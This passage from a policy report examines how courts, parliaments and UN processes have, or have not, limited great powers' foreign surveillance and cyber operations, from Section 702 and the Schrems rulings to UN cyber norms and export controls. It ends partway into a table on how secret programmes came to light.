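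The trend has continued. Rudd told the Senate that the 2026 national cyber strategy gave his command "additional operational latitude". Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, said in September that commanders were asking for more cyber operations than her forces could supply (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). The Pentagon was also preparing a strategy that emphasised offensive operations, according to *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta 2026).

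### Why they held back

Fear of spillover is the best-supported explanation for restraint. It stopped the planned attack on Iraq's banks, and the checks built into Stuxnet, which the United States did use, reflect the same concern. But this fear protects a target only when damage could spread from it to places the attacker cares about, so an isolated network like the one at Natanz gives its owner no such protection.

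Legal doubt about Congress's rights was part of the reason the United States held back in Libya. Once Congress had settled the matter, lawyers had less reason to object. The fear of setting a precedent has also faded, judging by how openly generals now describe hacking Iran in the first hours of a war.

States use a tool sparingly when they want to protect it, and the Ferrari remark suggests that this was a factor in 2011. At Natanz, the attackers did damage slowly for the same reason, so that the attack could go on for longer.

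Nitro Zeus is a different kind of case because the United States shelved it when the nuclear deal with Iran made it unnecessary. The implants would have been useful again after the deal collapsed in 2018, but nobody has reported what happened to them.

Threatened penalties were the only one of these restraints that came from outside the state doing the hacking. They influenced China in 2015 because Washington could hurt Chinese companies that depended on American customers and banks. Iraq, Libya and Iran had no comparable leverage over the United States.

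## What courts and parliaments could stop

China made its 2015 pledge under threat of American sanctions. People whose messages a foreign agency had collected could not make such a threat, so they needed a judge or legislator to act for them. American and British institutions ended some practices, but mostly ones that affected their own residents. Foreigners did better in European courts, especially when a ruling could interrupt trade.

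### What the American overseers see

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. The chief justice assigns ordinary federal judges to it for up to seven years. They sit in secret and normally hear only the government's side. In a traditional case, the government asks to watch one target and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

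Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets intelligence agencies choose targets without a judge approving each one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), officials instead send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court their rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the collected data. The court checks the rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and then approves them for up to a year or demands changes. In 2025 the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

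The judges see even less of what the NSA does outside the United States. That work rests mostly on Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981. Under the order, the NSA can target foreigners abroad without a court's approval.

The intelligence committees of the House and the Senate can ask about both kinds of collection and influence the agencies' budgets, but their members may not tell the public what they learn. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, asked James Clapper at a public hearing whether the agency collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden could not contradict him without revealing classified information, and the public learned about the bulk collection from Snowden three months later.

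The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which has five members when full, can read classified files and publish its conclusions. Its task is to make sure that counterterrorism does not override privacy and civil liberties, and until 2014 it had concentrated on those of Americans.

A foreigner who wants to sue over American surveillance faces several obstacles. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican man from American agents' warrantless search of his homes in Mexico. Anyone who sues must also show that the government harmed them in particular, which is difficult when the surveillance is secret. In February 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to Section 702 by Amnesty International and others on that ground. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, later sued, citing a leaked NSA slide that showed Wikipedia's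 logo. The courts dismissed that case too, because the government could not have defended itself without revealing state secrets.

### What they stopped

The secret court's best-known rebuke came in October 2011, in Judge John Bates's ruling on Section 702 collection. The NSA had told him that its Upstream taps could not always separate messages that email services often sent in a bundle. If one message in a bundle mentioned a target, the NSA collected them all. Bates estimated that it was collecting up to 56,000 messages a year between people inside the United States. He held that the rules for handling the bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme.

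The NSA then set apart the bundles most likely to contain domestic messages and agreed to delete them after two years instead of five. Bates approved the new rules within two months. The taps kept running throughout, so foreigners gained almost nothing. Bates had also depended on the NSA to report the problem, which it did about three years after the court first approved the programme.

In 2017, after its analysts had repeatedly broken the newer rules, the NSA stopped collecting messages that mentioned a target but were not sent to or from one. The agency did this to protect Americans, though the change also spared some foreigners from having their messages collected.

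Ending bulk phone-record collection was a bigger victory. From 2006 the court repeatedly ordered phone companies to give the NSA records of nearly all their customers' calls, including local ones. Snowden revealed this in June 2013. In January 2014 PCLOB concluded that the programme was illegal and had made no concrete difference to any counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. Congress banned it the following month, and it ended that November. After that, the phone companies kept the records and the NSA had to request specific ones.

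The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) credits the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) with helping to persuade Congress to curb the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. But the secret surveillance court had approved the programme for seven years before the leak, and the congressional intelligence committees had known about it. Congress acted after voters learned that their own records were being collected. The board also planned to publish a study of Executive Order 12333, which matters more to foreigners, by the end of 2016. It missed that date, lost its quorum, and issued only a short public report in 2021.

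Later disputes have also concerned Americans, whose messages the NSA collects when they write to a foreign target. The FBI may search this material without a warrant, and it has admitted to improper searches for people connected with the 2020 racial justice protests and the 2021 attack on the Capitol, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Stricter rules cut the FBI's searches for Americans from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a federal judge in New York became the first to rule that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for these searches in February 2025, and the case is on appeal. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, and notes that the secret court has agreed four times.

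### Britain's tribunal

Until the law changed in 2016, British ministers could sign interception warrants without a judge's approval. Commissioners, who were retired senior judges, inspected a sample afterwards. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee took evidence in private. Chris Huhne, who sat in the cabinet and on the National Security Council until 2012, wrote after Snowden's leak that neither body had been told about Tempora, GCHQ's store of cable traffic.

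People who think an agency has spied on them unlawfully can complain to Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal. It is easier to bring a case there than in an American court, because the tribunal can read secret files and complainants don't first have to prove they were spied on. But in its first 15 years it never ruled against an intelligence service.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal first ruled against a British intelligence agency on 6 February 2015, in a case brought by Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other groups. It held that GCHQ had been receiving data from the NSA's PRISM and Upstream programmes unlawfully, because the safeguards were secret. However, the government had outlined the safeguards during the case, and the tribunal decided that this had made the practice lawful from December 2014, so GCHQ did not have to stop receiving the data.

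Later that year the tribunal found that GCHQ had broken its own rules when handling the emails of Amnesty and the Legal Resources Centre in South Africa. It awarded no compensation. The finding on the Legal Resources Centre is a rare case of a great power's judges upholding a foreign organisation's complaint.

In 2016 the tribunal held that people living abroad could not rely on the European Convention on Human Rights against British surveillance, because they were outside Britain's jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this in 2023, in a case brought by an Italian living in Germany and an American. It reasoned that the interception and searching took place in Britain, wherever the victims were.

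The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires a judge to approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has signed them. It also gives the agencies explicit legal authority for bulk interception and hacking. After the scandal, GCHQ had closer supervision and a firmer legal basis for most of what it had been doing.

### Schrems and the price of data

European courts had more influence over Washington than any other foreign courts, though they never ruled directly on the NSA's conduct. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately, so judges could decide whether American law met that standard and, if it did not, stop companies from relying on a transfer agreement.

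Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator in 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could read it. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which in October 2015 struck down Safe Harbor, an arrangement that more than 4,000 companies were using to transfer data. Its successor, Privacy Shield, offered Europeans an ombudsperson in the US State Department to look into complaints. The court struck that down in July 2020. It found that Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the agencies.

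These rulings won American concessions because companies needed the data. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for continuing to transfer data to the United States after the second judgment. American technology companies had reason to press Washington for a new agreement, whereas Germany's anger over Merkel's phone had done them little harm.

President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of 2022 requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate. It lets people from approved countries, including the EU's members and Britain, complain to an American official and then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court. The attorney general chooses the court's judges from outside the government, and their decisions bind the intelligence agencies. Complainants receive a standard reply that does not disclose whether the agencies spied on them. Brazil is not an approved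 country, so its citizens cannot use the procedure.

It is hard to tell how much the Schrems rulings changed at the NSA. None of them shut down a programme, and the judges never saw the agency's files. The rulings improved foreigners' legal position, which American judges had refused to do. American critics said the standard was one-sided, since the EU's treaties leave national security to its members and the EU's Court of Justice has less say over the French or German services than its Schrems rulings implied. The criticism has some merit, although the same court limited member states' bulk collection of phone and internet records in October 2020.

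### Judges who gave foreigners rights

In May 2021, in a case that followed from Snowden's leak, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception had violated the right to privacy. The court objected that ministers rather than an independent body had approved the warrants, without seeing the categories of search terms that analysts would use, and that GCHQ needed no prior approval for terms that pointed to a particular person. It also found that Britain had protected journalists' material too weakly.

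But the court accepted bulk interception itself, as long as safeguards applied at every stage, and found nothing wrong with the rules for receiving intelligence from the NSA. One dissenting judge thought the ruling would allow mass surveillance in Europe. The judgment came eight years after the leak, when Britain had already replaced the law in question, so it mainly set conditions for the future.

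Foreign journalists, including the Azerbaijani reporter Khadija Ismayilova, challenged the law under which the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, intercepted communications between foreigners abroad. The government argued that the constitution did not protect them. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution bound the German state wherever it acted, and gave parliament until the end of 2021 to write a new law. The BND may still intercept in bulk, but a council staffed by senior judges now has to approve much of the work in advance.

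Germany's example suggests that a country's own courts can protect foreigners from its spies. German and American judges faced a similar question about how far a constitution reaches and answered it differently. Germany's service is also much less powerful than the NSA, so the German government had less to lose from such protection.

### Two criminal inquiries

Belgium and Germany also investigated spying as a crime, but neither inquiry led to a trial. Belgian federal prosecutors investigated the Belgacom hack for about five years after it became public in 2013. Belgian newspapers reported in 2018 that the prosecutors had concluded GCHQ was probably responsible, and that Britain had refused to help because doing so could endanger its sovereignty, security and public order. Belgium and Britain were then both in the EU, but EU rules on judicial cooperation let a state refuse on such grounds,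 and the prosecutors had no other way to question GCHQ's staff.

Germany's federal prosecutor, Harald Range, opened an inquiry into the tapping of Merkel's phone in June 2014 and closed it a year later, saying the evidence would not stand up in court. The published document was not an original NSA order, journalists declined to give further details, and the White House's careful statements did not amount to a confession. Obama had apologised to Merkel, according to her office, but a prosecutor needs a suspect and admissible proof.

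Germany's parliament did not get much further. A Bundestag inquiry took evidence for three years and learned that the BND had itself searched for European targets on the NSA's behalf. The government refused to give the inquiry the NSA's list of search terms, and the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016 because disclosure could have damaged cooperation with American intelligence. Germany could have punished its own officials, but it also wanted to keep receiving American intelligence.

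### Section 702, PCLOB and the data agreement in 2026

In 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 until 20 April 2026. As that date approached, attempts to renew it for five years and for 18 months failed. Congress then extended it to 30 April (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). A second extension, to 12 June, passed the House by 261 votes to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). Trump then picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence community temporarily. Democratic support collapsed (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026), and the law lapsed on 12 June.

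Collection continued because the secret court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and existing orders stay valid until they run out. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, says the approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk being held in contempt. In 2008 Yahoo resisted orders issued under an earlier surveillance law that had since expired, and the court made it comply.

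In November Trump's intelligence chiefs and attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority took office. This was still unsettled on 18 November. Opponents want to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages, a change that would not help foreigners.

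If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual order, based on probable cause, for each foreigner whose messages it wants from an American company. This would protect foreigners more than any reform since Snowden, even though it would result from an argument about Americans' privacy. The protection might not last, because two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration in June to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service.

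The March ruling is still secret, though two senior senators asked for its release in April. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of misusing Section 702 and breaking the law to hide it. The privacy group EPIC has gone to court over a surveillance ruling that was 72 days overdue for release.

PCLOB needs three members for a quorum but has had only one, the Republican Beth Williams, since Trump removed its three Democrats in early 2025. Two of the dismissed members sued and won in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court in Washington, suspended that decision. The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). In 2026 the Supreme Court decided that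 presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). In November, James was still urging the appeals court to side with the dismissed members (2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*).

Staff can still publish reports. In April they praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might now be searching Americans' messages too little. The warning may be right, but the emphasis is surprising for a body that used to look mainly for abuses. Critics dismissed the report as the work of one member.

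PCLOB's condition matters in Europe because Biden's order relies on the board to review each year whether American agencies follow the rules, as The Record reported when Trump dismissed the board's Democrats. The current EU–US agreement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, rests on that order. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the agreement and lost in September 2025. The judges held that American protections did not have to be identical to European ones, according to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice that October, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) reported, and the case still appears to be pending.

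Rath reported in July, in *Datentransfers in die USA* (2026), that Schrems was planning a new lawsuit because of the Slaughter ruling. noyb, the group he founded, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the ruling removed the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies that join the agreement. The officials Duball quoted in November did not think the ruling endangered the agreement. But the European Commission defended both earlier arrangements until the court struck them down, and it has an interest in keeping data moving, so its confidence is weak evidence of how the judges will rule.

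### China and Russia

The Ministry of State Security is formally part of China's government, but the Communist Party controls it through commissions including the Central National Security Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 forbids officers to abuse their powers and lets people report them. Complaints go to a higher intelligence office or another state body, and the party also controls the courts. In 2018 a court sentenced Ma Jian, a former vice-minister of state security, to life in prison, but his conviction was for corruption.

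Russian law gives parliament, the courts and prosecutors a role in supervising the FSB, but prosecutors may not examine its informants or methods. The president directs the FSB. The GRU answers to the defence ministry and the president.

Until 2022 Russians could also go to the European Court of Human Rights. In December 2015 the court ruled for Roman Zakharov, a St Petersburg publisher who had challenged the equipment that phone companies must install for the FSB. Officers were supposed to have a judge's permission to listen, but they did not have to show it to the company, and the equipment let them listen without it. The same month Russia passed a law that allowed its Constitutional Court to declare the European court's rulings unenforceable. The Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia stopped being bound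 by the European Convention on Human Rights that September.

No court or parliament in China or Russia has publicly stopped or limited a foreign surveillance or hacking operation. Secret limits may exist, since the American ruling of 2011 was secret for almost two years. But the president could not dismiss the judges who made that ruling, and neither country has a comparable body to oversee its spies.

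American prosecutors charged Dmitry Dokuchaev, an FSB officer, in 2017 over the theft of data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. Two years later, a Moscow court sent him to prison for treason rather than for the theft.

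## How great powers resisted binding limits

A government that objects to being spied on can rarely take the other state's agencies to court, but it can ask that state to promise not to spy on it. Germany asked the United States for such a promise in 2013. That same year, Germany and Brazil asked the United Nations to strengthen privacy rights against foreign surveillance. Russia had been pressing the UN for rules on information security since 1998. The United States resisted all of these efforts. Russia and China called for binding rules but, according to the governments they targeted, kept breaking into other countries' networks.

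### Germany asks for a no-spy agreement

On 5 August 2013, two months after the first Snowden leaks, German officials travelled to Washington to negotiate a "no-spy" agreement between the NSA and the BND. Two days later Merkel and her foreign minister knew that the Obama administration had agreed only to consider one, according to DW's *Merkel knew 'no spy' agreement with the NSA was a no-go* (2015). Her chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, nevertheless announced on 12 August that the Americans had offered a deal, and her spokesman then said there would be one. An election was six weeks away, and other parties later accused Merkel's party of misleading voters.

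The news in October that the NSA had tapped Merkel's phone made an agreement more urgent for Berlin, and her adviser Christoph Heusgen pressed Susan Rice for one. In December, the New York Times reported that Rice had told the Germans the United States would not set a precedent. The NSA had many other third-party partners, and Washington would have struggled to explain to France or Japan why Germany deserved better treatment. Obama promised only not to tap Merkel's own phone, and the Germans ended the talks.

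When Merkel visited the White House in May 2014, Obama said, "We do not have a blanket no-spy agreement with any country". He said there were instead procedures agreed between intelligence services, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Germany fail to reach surveillance agreement*. Merkel said the two governments still disagreed about proportionality. Obama also denied making an offer and then withdrawing it, as Volz reported in *Obama*. According to the German files, Secretary of State John Kerry was willing to discuss the idea but made no firm promise, which supports Obama's denial.

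France had come closer to a no-spy agreement a few years earlier. Admiral Dennis Blair, Obama's first Director of National Intelligence, worked one out with the French and meant to follow it with one for Germany, but the White House stopped him. Charles Cogan, a former CIA officer, describes this in The Huffington Post's *Coming on a Year After the Snowden Revelations* and thinks the dispute contributed to Blair's early departure. If the White House feared that one agreement would lead to another, Blair's plans for Germany made that fear reasonable.

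Even the Five Eyes rely on custom rather than a written promise. Cogan gathered on a visit to London in 1984 that the Americans could not run operations there without British consent. That custom had grown out of decades of sharing intelligence, so Germany could not get the same treatment simply by asking. A signed agreement might also have done less for Germany than its politicians suggested. Berlin could not see the NSA's list of targets, so it would have needed another leak to find out whether the Americans were keeping their word.

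### Russia's proposal and the eleven norms

Russia introduced the first UN resolution on information security in 1998, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. The United States was then far ahead in the field, so it had more to lose from limits than any other country.

The UN referred the question to a series of expert groups. Governments chose the 15 to 25 members of each group, who met in private and could publish a report only if all of them agreed. The first group could not agree on one in 2005. In 2013 a group that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. The 2015 group added 11 voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, attack the emergency teams that respond to hacks, or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful operations. The norms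 also encourage states to report software flaws, but they do not mention espionage.

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. That afternoon, Sandworm's hackers caused the first of their blackouts in Ukraine.

The norm on infrastructure covers operations that damage infrastructure or impair its use. An intruder who only waits in a water company's network has done neither, so a state could argue that prepositioning complies. Meyer (2026), a retired Canadian diplomat, disagrees in *Global Cyber Security*, citing malware in adversaries' power grids and water systems as evidence that states often ignore the norms.

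In 2017 the next expert group broke down over whether its report should say that the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyber operations. The United States wanted it to, and its delegate complained that some governments seemed to want no limits on their conduct. Cuba publicly refused, and Russia and China reportedly shared its objections. Cuba was still objecting in July 2026, when its delegate said that treating a cyberattack like a military one would let the victim claim a right to use force in self-defence, although no impartial body exists to decide where an attack came from. This is a reasonable fear for a weak state, because a stronger one could accuse it of hacking and then bomb it.

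In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival processes. Russia sponsored a working group open to every member state, and the United States sponsored another small expert group. Both produced agreed reports in 2021, but only the open format continued. Its final report, which members adopted by consensus on 11 July 2025, kept the 11 norms and left open how international law applies in practice. It also established a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* counts it as a success that members avoided the treaty negotiations a small group led by Russia had wanted.

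### The Global Mechanism in 2026

Delegates to the UN's new cybersecurity mechanism first met in March 2026 but could not agree on an agenda. Russia and Iran wanted the item on international law to mention gaps in the law and possible new binding obligations, and the EU saw this as an attempt to renegotiate the 2025 report, according to Binding Hook's *From launch to delivery, the UN's new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides* (2026).

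López found a compromise, and in July members adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), when she opened the debate on international law she described the item as including possible gaps and further binding obligations "if appropriate". Russia and Iran seem to have got much of the wording they wanted, but no negotiations. The American delegate, according to the same transcript, refused to support any language suggesting that new obligations were needed and called such proposals a "stalking horse for treaty-making".

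Members also argued over who could attend. Of the 92 outside organisations that applied, 50 failed to get in, because a single state could block an applicant without giving a reason, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Eight states had objected, and López could not persuade them to change their minds, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting. Britain complained that the excluded experts included University of Exeter scholars who had helped write a handbook on how the law applies.

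Two working groups of the UN's Global Mechanism are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. The UN disarmament research institute's summary, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, reports that both will deal with protecting critical infrastructure. They may produce useful advice, but the Global Mechanism cannot act as an outside check. It decides by consensus, so a state that had broken the norms could block any finding against itself.

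### Who wants a treaty

Russia argues that states can interpret voluntary norms as they please, so only a treaty can hold everyone to the same rules. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information security association NAIIS, says that new obligations should draw on Moscow's proposed UN convention on information security. China considers the proposal a good basis for talks. Its delegate told the July session that the taboo on cyber warfare had been "blatantly breached", and that technology companies' involvement in wars made it harder to tell civilians from combatants. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) adds that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology without coercion.

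The United States says that existing law is sufficient and that states should carry out the norms they have already accepted. France said that the keenest supporters of a treaty were the states "trampling existing international law underfoot". Britain's delegate said that states have a right to use cyber capabilities within the law. Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* reports that in the 2025 talks the United States, Canada and Australia opposed wording that would have reserved digital technology for "exclusively peaceful purposes", arguing that states already use it in wars.

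Western governments also distrust the phrase "information security", because Russia and China apply it to what people say online as well as to computers. In 2011 the two countries and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct under which governments would cooperate to curb information that incites secessionism or undermines another country's political and social stability. A government could use such a rule to demand that others silence its exiled critics. The objection has become more awkward as European states have grown more worried about disinformation. Ukraine told the July session that a Russian speech was itself disinformation. Portugal responded to the same worry by reminding members of their duty to protect free expression, including anonymous speech.

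The states with least power are divided over a treaty. Algeria supports one, and Brazil is open to one later. Kiribati, which has 120,000 people and sent three delegates to the talks, told the session that it could neither prevent a cyberattack nor retaliate, and that international law was its only defence. Yet it asked members to wait before pursuing a treaty. It had spent three years negotiating the UN cybercrime convention, and its delegate said that at the end its networks "were not one day better defended". Other Pacific states also wanted help with applying existing law first. Demand for a treaty therefore comes mainly from Russia, China and some of their partners, while many of the states that most need protection have other priorities.

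### What the same states did

Russia has asked for binding rules for years, while Western governments say it has been attacking Ukraine's electricity, heating and telephone systems. A week before the July session, Britain and the EU's members blamed the FSB for the attack on Polish energy plants, and Romania raised the matter in New York, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia denies the accusations. Its proposals could be cynical, since it has known for years that Washington will refuse. It could also want a treaty that would restrain a stronger rival, and be using its own weapons until it gets one. Public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

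China asks great powers to use cyber technology cautiously, but American agencies say that Chinese state hackers have spent years inside the networks of American utilities. China denies this. No government has reported that these hackers cut off a service, so China contradicts its own position less openly than Russia does.

The United States refuses a treaty that would limit it, which is consistent with its conduct, but it is less consistent about the voluntary norms, which it urges others to follow. If American hackers did cut the power in Caracas in January, they disrupted the kind of service the norms are meant to protect. Pawlak and Painter (2026) write in *Resetting Cyber Relations with the United States* that the use of offensive cyber capabilities in Venezuela and Iran will make it harder for Washington to present itself as a champion of international law. They find its formal positions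 largely unchanged. In January 2026, however, the United States left both the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights on the internet, and a forum that helps poorer countries improve their cybersecurity.

### Why nobody can count exploits and footholds

Arms control has worked best when each side could count the other's weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the two countries destroy almost 2,700 missiles. Missiles are large, are built in factories that satellites can photograph, and still work after an inspector has counted them.

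An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It fits on a USB stick and is easy to copy, so an inspector who watched a government delete one could not know whether other copies existed. To confirm what the exploit did, the inspector would also have to learn which flaw it used, and could then warn the manufacturer or pass the flaw to their own government to use. A state that declared its zero-days, which rely on flaws unknown to the manufacturer, would therefore risk losing them. Companies that test their clients' defences also write exploits, so possessing one does not prove hostile plans.

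A dormant foothold is even harder to count, because it may be only a stolen password. It is also in the victim's network, so inspectors would have to search the target country's utilities for logins that look normal. American agencies took years to find Volt Typhoon's footholds in their own country. A search would also soon be out of date, since an expelled intruder can come back through another device.

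These difficulties make it unrealistic to limit what states possess, but they are a weaker argument against banning particular acts. Everyone notices a blackout, and the victim can investigate it, as Poland did. States have also signed treaties without inspections before, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union broke it with a large secret programme, but the ban still gave other governments a clear rule to cite against Moscow. Washington's preference for voluntary norms over a treaty probably has more to do with keeping its freedom to act than with the difficulty of verification, since nobody verifies the norms either.

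Governments draw opposite conclusions from the difficulty of attributing cyber operations. South Korea cites their speed and anonymity as reasons to focus on applying existing law, while Iran and Algeria cite similar features as reasons to write new law. Russia wants a rule requiring accusers to provide evidence. Without a neutral investigator, such a rule would mostly protect hackers, because accusers seldom publish their full evidence.

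In 2017 Microsoft called for an independent organisation, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would investigate attacks by states and publish its findings, but none exists. The Swiss group ICT4Peace has proposed the milder step of having states review one another's compliance, as they do on human rights at the UN. Although Russia wants binding rules, it said in July that it would discuss a checklist for carrying out the existing norms only if the list stayed voluntary and did not become "a form of reporting by some states to others".

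### The dispute over privacy abroad

In September 2013 Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, told the UN General Assembly that American spying on her country broke international law. Brazil and Germany then drafted a resolution on privacy in the digital age. According to a leaked American negotiating paper published by Foreign Policy, Washington wanted to remove any suggestion that states' duty to respect privacy applied outside their own territory. Britain, Canada and Australia also worked to soften the text.

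They partly succeeded in weakening the resolution. The first draft expressed concern about human rights violations and abuses that might result from surveillance, including surveillance abroad. The final version referred to the "negative impact" that surveillance abroad may have on human rights, without calling it a violation. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 18 December 2013. Such resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly used this one to request a report from the UN's human rights chief. The report, published in 2014, concluded that a state's human rights duties could extend to people whose communications it intercepted abroad.

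The legal dispute concerns the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. Each state promises to respect the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States holds that a person must meet both conditions, so the covenant would not protect a Brazilian in Brazil from the NSA. The UN committee that monitors the covenant holds that meeting either condition is enough.

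Harold Koh, the State Department's top lawyer, argued in a 2010 memo that the American reading was wrong. The words about territory came from a 1950 American proposal, made when the United States was occupying parts of Germany and Japan and did not want to have to pass laws for the people there. Koh thought this narrow purpose did not free the government from respecting rights in its own actions abroad. The Obama administration told the committee in March 2014 that the American position had not changed.

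Even on the committee's reading, it is unclear whether a state that intercepts someone's emails has jurisdiction over that person, since it controls the messages but not the person. The European Court of Human Rights avoided this problem in 2023 by treating the interception as having happened in Britain. The covenant is also hard to enforce. China signed it in 1998 but never ratified it. American courts do not apply it directly, and of the four states only Russia lets individuals complain to the committee, whose findings are not binding.

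Obama issued directive PPD-28 a month after the resolution. As with Merkel's phone, he voluntarily accepted limits that his government refused to make binding, so a later president could withdraw them without breaking any agreement.

### The limits that states accepted

Governments found it easier to restrict companies and criminals than their own agencies. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology, added intrusion software and some systems for monitoring internet traffic to its lists. Members are supposed to require companies to get a licence to export these products, but each member decides for itself whether to grant one. Security researchers complained that the wording could stop them from sharing information about flaws, and members narrowed it in 2017. The United States did not put the controls on intrusion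 tools into effect until 2022.

The United States, Britain and Russia belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but China and Israel, the home countries of Geedge and NSO, do not. Its controls cover only exports, so they do not limit how the NSA or GCHQ use their own tools. Biden's 2023 order against commercial spyware did not limit American agencies' own tools either. It told the agencies not to buy products that endangered national security or that foreign governments had misused.

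In 2024 Britain and France began talks known as the Pall Mall Process, which led to a voluntary code for governments that buy or regulate hacking tools, but sales continue. Pakistan, whose authorities run a large interception system, told the July session that buyers often use surveillance tools without safeguards.

Russia proposed the UN cybercrime convention, a binding treaty that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It requires members to make hacking and online fraud crimes and to help one another collect electronic evidence, and it takes effect once 40 states have ratified it. The United States did not sign it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. By July 2026 it had 78 signatures, according to Russia's delegate. Russia and Iran present the convention as proof that the world needs new treaties on digital technology, but it mainly concerns criminals and does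 not regulate espionage or cyberattacks by a state's own services. Human rights groups fear that it will help repressive governments obtain data on their critics abroad.

Other promises were voluntary. Apart from the 2015 pledge between the United States and China on commercial secrets, the best known is the Paris Call of 2018, a French initiative to protect civilians and infrastructure from cyberattacks. The United States joined in 2021, while Russia and China stayed out. In June 2021 Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure, including energy, water and communications, that he said should be off limits. Putin made no public commitment to respect it. Eight months later, a cyberattack that Western governments blame on Russia hit Viasat's satellite network.

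## How secret programmes came to light, and how long it took

Outsiders learned of great powers' spying and hacking from leaked files, from computer faults that somebody investigated, from security companies and from governments accusing one another. This usually took years. A programme's exposure lag is the time between its start and its becoming public.

### Ten programmes

It is hard to date both the start of a secret programme and its exposure. A programme can begin with a signed agreement or a first intrusion, and journalists may suspect it decades before anyone can prove it. The table dates each programme's start from the earliest evidence that it was running. For its exposure, the table gives the dates of the first public report and of the documents or detailed accounts that made the main facts public.

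| Programme | Began | First public report | Main facts public | Lag in years | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKUSA agreement (US, Britain) | March 1946 | 1972 | June 2010 | 26, then 64 | Former NSA analyst; later, official release |
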